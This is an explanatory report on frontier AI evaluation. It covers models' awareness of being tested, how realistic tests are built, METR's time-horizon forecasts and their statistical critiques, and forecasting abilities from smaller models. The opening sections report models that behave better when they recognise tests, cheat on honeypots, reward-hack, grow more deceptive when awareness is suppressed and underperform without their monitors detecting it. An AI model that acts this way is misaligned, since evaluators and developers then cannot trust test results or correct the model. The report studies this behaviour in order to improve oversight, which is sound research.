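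Comparisons that use a single method still show awareness rising, including in the newest models. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced significantly more awareness than earlier models, and described Claude Mythos 5's awareness as significant and not always verbalised.

Models may become more aware that they are being tested even when obvious clues are removed from training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a short training run in which this awareness increased even though researchers had filtered out examples that showed it. Hobbhahn expects the same in any modern model trained with reinforcement learning, but one small run is limited evidence for such a general claim.

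### How awareness changes the results

A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere, so how often it does so matters less than how this awareness affects its behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate in its Mythos 5.2 card of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Telling a model that it is being tested can show whether that knowledge changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a honeypot task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also had a nearly perfect record on most of peralice's honeypots, but it cheated on another task whose flaws weren't planted as a honeypot. The work took a couple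 of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a low cheating rate on honeypots can partly reflect skill at recognising them.

Researchers with deeper access can suppress the internal signals instead. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and became slightly more deceptive, according to *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*. Both experiments suggest that tests make these models look better behaved than they are.

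A simple calculation shows when this bias becomes serious. Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate *u* in the rest. Testers will observe a rate of

*m* = (1 − *a*)*u*.

The true rate is twice the observed one if the model recognises half of the tests, and 20 times the observed one if it recognises 95%. If it recognises all of them, the tests can't measure *u*. On these assumptions, correcting for Astra's voiced awareness of 50.6% would raise its rate of falsifying data only from 0.17% to about 0.34%. Awareness that Astra doesn't voice is a larger worry, especially if it recognises the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave.

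Apollo declined to draw a conclusion about Astra's alignment. It had only three days for testing, with high-volume access to the model's reasoning on two of them, and the model showed high rates of evaluation awareness. Apollo therefore judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo had already reached a similar view of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, believing that more testing would yield little evidence about that model's alignment without substantial further experiments. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the same model's sabotage risk, its main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness.

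Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to detect awareness that a model does not voice and to test the effect of changing it. Without this access, evaluators depend on the developer's experiments to judge how far to trust their own results.

Awareness of being tested could also distort capability tests if a model used it to underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. By the time of its trends report, AISI had not detected any model deliberately underperforming without being instructed to, but this finding becomes less reassuring as models get better at hiding underperformance.

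### More realistic tests

If models behave differently because they notice that a test is artificial, testers can try to make the test more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried this with Petri and measured the *realism win rate*, which is how often a judge shown a simulated transcript and a real one picks the simulation as real. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulation about 50% of the time. Supplying the auditor with system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real deployments raised the average rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

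The audits looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The added realism did not significantly change how often the models did this. The artificial details may not have affected this behaviour much, but the judge could still usually identify the simulation, so the tested models may have recognised it too.

OpenAI starts from real work instead. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation and had each model produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the responses of the software tools. In comparisons with the original transcripts, the judge picked Astra's simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, much closer to 50% than in the Petri audits. (The two rates come from different judges and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.)

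Astra's behaviour received 34 flags at the second-highest level of severity and Sol's received 73. Neither received any at the highest level. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model said it might be being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced awareness of testing doesn't explain the difference. Awareness that the models didn't voice might explain it. The difference could also come from OpenAI's monitor, which judged misbehaviour from written reasoning, where Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating details.

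Even these realistic simulations retained some clues that they were tests. Astra voiced awareness of this in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI gives the 0.76% figure less weight because several models had produced the original transcripts. The simulations also covered only internal coding, so they are weaker evidence about how customers' agents behave.

Realistic tests are hardest to build for the situations where a failure would matter most. Replayed coding tasks are ordinary, but they seldom give a model the chance to blackmail someone or escape its developer's control. Scenarios that do offer such a chance are unusual, which makes them easier for the model to recognise as tests. In Anthropic's testing, the clear cases of Mythos Preview voicing awareness that it was being tested came mainly from extreme scenarios, such as one in which the auditor said that a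 misaligned AI had stolen the model, and from scenarios that were openly tests.

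## Forecasts from trends across successive models

When the scores of successive models form a trend, testers can extend it to estimate what models that don't exist yet will be able to do. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this because their scores can't exceed 100%. METR's time horizon avoids that ceiling by measuring ability in hours of human work, and many forecasts of AI progress are now based on it.

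### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the models get. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of 2 and 8 hours give √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked usable human times for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

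METR then runs each model six times on every task, checks the runs for reward hacking, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β). If α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes.

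The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio when they introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). But the 80% figure is not separate evidence about reliability. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't vary independently. If a model solves more of the hardest tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even if it does no worse on any task.

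A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. That person is a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and an experienced employee might need much less time. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, so its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original estimate. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

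### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its estimates in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the doubling time is 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set and is 131 days with the new one, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty. The interval doesn't cover every change that a different set of tasks could bring.

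| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

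The first five rows are from the January revision. The Opus 4.6 figures are from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos Preview figures are from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

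The upper ends of the intervals are so high because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability. By early 2026, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). With so few failures, the fitted curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks.

### From a horizon to a date

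If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the horizon after *t* days is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *h*₀ is the horizon now and *d* is the doubling time in days. Reaching a horizon *H* therefore takes *d* log₂(*H*/*h*₀) days. Take *H* = 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and *d* = 131 days. From 14.5 hours, the wait is 131 × log₂(167/14.5) ≈ 460 days. Most of the uncertainty comes from the starting point:

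| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | From the low end | From the central estimate | From the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published (6, 14.5 and 98 hours) | 630 days | 460 days | 100 days |
| Corrected (5.3, 12 and 66 hours) | 650 days | 500 days | 175 days |

The choice of trend matters about as much. Starting from 12 hours, models would reach month-long tasks in about 340 days at the post-2024 rate and 745 days at the rate for the whole period. Reasonable choices therefore give dates from a few months to two years after Opus 4.6, even if progress stays perfectly exponential.

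Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how such an extrapolation can go wrong. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for faster recent growth and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was noisy, as Cotra acknowledged, but on a logarithmic scale it represented more than half of the growth expected for the year, in under two months.

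### The trend in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute tracks a similar measure for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and models it tested afterwards exceeded even this faster trend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May the institute was describing the doubling time as a matter of a few months.

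A company that wanted its defences ready before hacking ability grew eightfold (three doublings) would have expected to have 24 months in November, but only 14 in February. A larger token budget can also improve results. In the institute's tests, a twentyfold increase took recent models from 2-hour to 14-hour tasks. That gain equals 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the February rate. Unless testers keep the budget constant or report it with the results, they can mistake the effect of a larger budget for progress.

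A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes on particular targets. On the Zero Energy network, for instance, OpenAI's models went from failing every run to completing every run within one generation.

### Using a trend to argue that coming models are safe

METR has used extrapolation in a safety argument. It takes the current horizon, assumes rapid growth over the next few months, and checks whether the projected horizon would still be too short for a model to cause serious harm. If so, the developer can continue development for those months without its models becoming dangerous in the way the test measures.

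METR made this argument about GPT-5 in August 2025 and about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, that November. In the later report, METR extrapolated aggressively over six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It also relied on the model's written reasoning and on what OpenAI told it about training and expected capabilities. The dangers it considered included AI speeding up AI research. METR said it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.

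Horizons then grew faster than the published trends. METR had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 173 minutes. Even with the 89-day doubling time, that would have grown to about 7 hours by mid-March 2026, when METR was testing Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and the low end of the interval was 8.5 hours. The change of tasks in January may explain part of the gap. If it had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimate as much as it raised GPT-5's, the projection would have been about 11 hours, which is within the interval for Mythos Preview.

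The conclusion about risk proved more accurate than the trend. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5, a still newer model, was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The large forecasting error did not overturn the conclusion because a few hours was so much shorter than several weeks.

By the spring of 2026 that gap had largely closed. If horizons double every 89 days, they grow about fourfold in six months. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon would then reach 66 hours, but the top of its interval would reach about 230 hours, well over a month of work. The same argument could therefore no longer rule out month-long tasks within six months.

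### The statistical critique

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, *f*, shared by all the models:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*).

Their main model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ. To compare the methods, they fitted each to some families of related tasks and scored its predictions on the others. Their estimates did better than those from METR's approach on all twelve measures.

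Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the critique gives little reason to revise the recent estimates.

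Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's horizons (*R*² = 0.996). METR's line may therefore track general ability on these tasks better than it tracks human time, strictly defined.

That distinction matters most for extrapolation. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty grows beyond that. If the curve had another flat stretch between 30 and 300 hours, a small gain in ability could multiply the horizon by ten. If the curve were steep, horizons might stall while models kept improving. The 167-hour target in the calculations above is in this untested range.

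The critique also shows that repeated runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the model-task pairs would have had all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, which fits METR's observation that GPT-5 always passes some tasks of a given length and always fails others.

This pattern makes it hard to predict reliability on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute, which would mean that the success rate halves each time a task gets longer by one horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Later analyses, including Ord's own, found that the chance of failure seems to fall as a task goes on, which would make agents more reliable on long projects, legitimate or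 not, than a constant rate implies.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison between tasks can't establish this, because the same pattern appears when some tasks are simply harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 10% chance in each hour of an easy one, and half the tasks are hard. It fails 30% of all tasks in the first hour. Most of those left are easy, so it fails only 24% of the tasks that remain in the second hour, though its hourly chance of failing each kind of task hasn't changed.

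### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed how METR timed people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

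Both findings follow from the formula. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the doubling time stays the same, but the forecast dates still move. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the dates by about 157 days at a 131-day doubling time. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would make the doubling time itself wrong. This could happen if, for example, METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

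METR's tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with data on real work inside AI companies. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

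Naam's comparison uses horizons estimated from an index that combines many benchmarks rather than measured ones, so some of the gap may come from errors in converting the index to horizons. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a given level of real-world ability by five doublings, or about 22 months, without changing the trend. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. If that continues, benchmark trends will overstate both the level of real-world ability and how fast it grows.

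Targeted training is one reason this could happen. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, points out that many of METR's longer tasks are hacking challenges and machine-learning exercises, which companies deliberately train their models to do. Only 14 tasks at that time covered the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two more successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Training on similar tasks is a smaller problem for forecasts of hacking or automated AI research, because those are the skills being forecast.

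### Why measurement is getting harder

METR needs longer tasks, but it can't easily time people on them. In the January revision, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR typically uses about four attempts per task, so timing people on one 167-hour task would take about 670 hours of skilled work. Estimating the time takes far less work, but it leaves forecasters with guesses for the longest tasks, where they most need measurements.

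On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

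Models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, but a choice of research direction can't be checked so quickly. Running a research programme requires both kinds of skill, so a trend fitted to checkable tasks may be of little use for predicting when models will be able to do it.

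Evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information than METR usually sees. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. If horizon growth sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 65, and the central wait for month-long tasks from 500 days to 250. This conversion is rough, because progress on a capability index may not carry over exactly to horizons.

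### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR couldn't set the limit. It relied instead on the trend across successive models, which the results fit, and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR also noticed weaknesses that a pass rate would have missed, such as misread instructions and a poor choice of what to measure in an open-ended research task.

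METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, relied mainly on information from the developer (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about capabilities and controls, and let METR interview an employee who follows AI research capabilities. METR supplemented this with its own tests, including a task that required open-ended research and a written report, and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

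METR used the same kinds of evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2. In its 9 November summary, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of the model's speedrun result, Anthropic's questionnaire answers and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.

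An outside test supports the first of these judgments. The second depends more on Anthropic's account of how its researchers use the model. That account may be better evidence than another saturated benchmark, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

The observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release and before METR had finished its deeper assessment of Anthropic, to which it refers readers for a broader view. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in that assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

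## Forecasts from small models and small samples

A developer can use a trend such as METR's time horizon to estimate roughly when some model will reach a given ability, but not whether the model it is about to train will have it. To estimate that, developers train much smaller models and extrapolate from them. Testers also have to extrapolate once a model exists, because they can try it only a few thousand times before it handles millions of requests, and the behaviour that matters may be too rare to appear in their sample.

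### Predicting a model's loss

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over a lot of text. An average loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14% (*e*^−2), and an average of 1.9 means about 15%.

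Loss falls very regularly as computing power grows. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of this *scaling law*:

*L*(*C*) = *c* / *C*^γ + *h*.

Here *C* is the computing used in training. Developers find the constants *c*, γ and *h* by training several small models. The constant *h* is the loss that would remain however much computing they used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If γ were 0.05, ten times as much computing would cut the loss above *h* by 11%, and a thousand times as much would cut it by 29%. Researchers have found that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer can often predict a large model's loss quite well before training it.

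Abilities are much harder to predict than loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a skill such as multiplying two-digit numbers affects only a tiny share of that text. Even on a single exam question, a model's mark is only loosely related to the amount of computing used to train it. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to see where performance becomes hard to predict. On one set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer correlated closely with computing (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong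 marks weakened the relationship further.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong one 1%. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. It is twice as likely to produce the correct answer, yet it gets the question wrong. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict how the probability of every wrong option changes.

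### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. LaMDA, a Google model, made the same jump at about 10^23.

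A lack of improvement across smaller models can mislead a forecaster. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, after training with about eight times as much computing as GPT-3. If dangerous abilities arrive in this way, testing smaller models might give no warning of them.

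Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability *q*, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability *q*^10.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
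|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a task takes ten independent steps, raising accuracy per step from 0.8 to 0.95 raises success on the whole task from 11% to 60%. Below about 0.6, gains in accuracy per step barely change the success rate. A tester who ran a model with an accuracy of 0.6 on 100 such tasks would have a 55% chance of recording no successes. When Schaeffer's team gave credit for partly correct sums, the jump in models' performance on addition became a gradual improvement, as Quanta Magazine described in 2024.

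This explains why a smooth improvement can look sudden on a chart. But it doesn't let a forecaster predict when accuracy per step will reach 0.95, and Barak notes in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) that nobody knows how to predict where a jump will occur. Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation and called it incomplete, because abilities also appeared abruptly on tasks where the model picks a single answer, which can't be partly correct. On six tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. This supports the idea of hidden progress, but they couldn't use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

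Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that models gave to correct answers on two broad exams, one in Chinese. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Both measures began to improve only after pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that occur together in several continuous measures, though only in small models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about how sudden these changes are.

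For catastrophic risk, the all-or-nothing score often matters most, because an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may achieve nothing. The scoring argument is therefore more useful as advice to testers than as reassurance. A tester who measures each step separately can see progress long before the first complete success. AISI does this by counting the steps completed on its simulated networks. But the tester has to know the steps in advance, and could still be surprised by an attack with a different structure.

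### Forecasting from models that already exist

A developer rarely has more than three to five comparable models of different sizes, which is too few to tell a steep curve from a jump. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling 77 public models from 21 families. They found that models that do well on one standard benchmark usually do well on others. A single weighted average of eight benchmarks accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three such combinations together accounted for about 97%.

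Within a family, this general score rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing, although some families get more out of the same computing than others. Accuracy on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy ≈ 1 / (1 + *e*^−(β*S* + α)),

where *S* is the model's general score (in practice a set of three scores) and α and β are constants for that task. When β*S* + α rises from −4 to −2, accuracy goes from 2% to 12%. When it rises from −2 to 0, accuracy goes from 12% to 50%. Equal gains in general ability can therefore look like stagnation followed by a leap, especially if the chart shows only five models.

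The researchers fitted this curve to 47 models trained with no more computing than Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, and they often correctly placed the point at which scores rose from near chance to high. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers fitted the curve to still weaker models because too many of the 47 already had near-perfect scores. They could also predict GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks from the results of weaker models.

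Unusually for this field, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models of the time. The predictions held up, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data because the researchers could not have adjusted the formulas to suit the new models.

However, the method calculates the new model's general score from that model's own benchmark results. It is therefore better suited to estimating the result of an expensive test from cheap ones than to predicting how a model that has not yet been trained will perform. The emergent tasks were also modest, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Success on these is weak evidence that the method would predict whether a model could take over a hardened network.

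Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, filled in the missing general score by using release dates to extrapolate the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then converted the predicted rating into a benchmark score. They used release dates because companies no longer publish how much computing their leading models take to train.

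In tests on 38 past models, this two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when the researchers predicted scores directly from the date. A version that used a general benchmark score instead of the rating did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but not all frontier models had the necessary scores.

Pimpale and colleagues made these forecasts for January 2026. "Low effort" means a simple scaffold, and "high effort" means the best public one.

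| Benchmark | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The choice of scaffold changes the software forecast by 33 points, far more than the method's typical error. A developer who predicted the model's general ability perfectly could therefore still badly misjudge how well it would perform for users.

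Pimpale and colleagues had also checked their method on question-answering benchmarks, sometimes over periods as short as two months, but used it to forecast the performance of agents almost a year ahead. Their 95% interval for when agents would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that the forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from models that had improved through pre-training, before companies began training models to use a lot of computation while answering.

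### Fine-tuning to see an ability early

None of these curves helps much when every existing model scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got a signal from such models by fine-tuning them on the task. Scores then began to rise at a higher pre-training loss, meaning in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, they began to rise in even weaker models.

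They described the rise with a bent line:

accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

*L* is the model's loss, *B* is its accuracy before the ability appears, and *A* is how fast accuracy grows afterwards. The bend is at loss *E*. To predict where it will be without fine-tuning, the researchers fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, *D*, and fitted

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*a* + *C*,

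where *k*, *a* and *C* are constants. They then extrapolated the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers fitted these curves on versions of a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable values) and checked them on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 of the true loss. They next withheld the strongest of the small versions to see how far ahead the method would work:

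| Benchmark | Largest lead, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

Even the best of these leads would not have covered the eightfold gap in training compute between GPT-3 and PaLM on the Word in Context benchmark. By comparison, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, as Snell and colleagues point out, but smaller models had already begun to show those abilities.

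Their forecast closest to the frontier was for Llama 2 on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The three public models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of them. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because Meta never released a Llama 2 that large.

The method also needs hundreds of worked examples, which a developer may not want to write for a dangerous task such as building a biological weapon. It may work less well for agents, which combine many skills over a long task. Snell and colleagues couldn't say whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of an ability or reveals one that was already there. The same uncertainty complicates tests for hidden abilities.

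### Warning signs inside the network

A developer could also watch a model's internals during training for a component that an ability depends on. Howe (2026) tried this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* with *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once in a text, a model capable of induction will predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. The induction circuit builds on a simpler one, which forms first and attends to the previous token.

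Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting values. The models developed induction in almost the same order as they formed the simpler circuit (a rank correlation of 0.977). The simpler circuit typically gave 975 steps' warning, about 15% of the training time. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected induction as it appeared.

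A forecaster also needs to know how often the alarm goes off for an ability that never develops. Howe trained further models that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none of them set off the alarm. Howe then built an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful by itself. In ten runs where induction could not form, the simpler previous-token circuit formed anyway and set off a false alarm every time. Requiring an early change in the model's behaviour at the same time removed every false alarm.

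The timing of the warning also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability. The ratio of the warning step to the ability step was steadier. It was typically 84% over 80 runs, so a warning at step 5,000 would predict induction at about step 5,950. Howe used this ratio to set a prediction range, then tested it on five new runs, all of which fell inside. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a range that captured only 55% of runs would still contain all five about 5% of the time.

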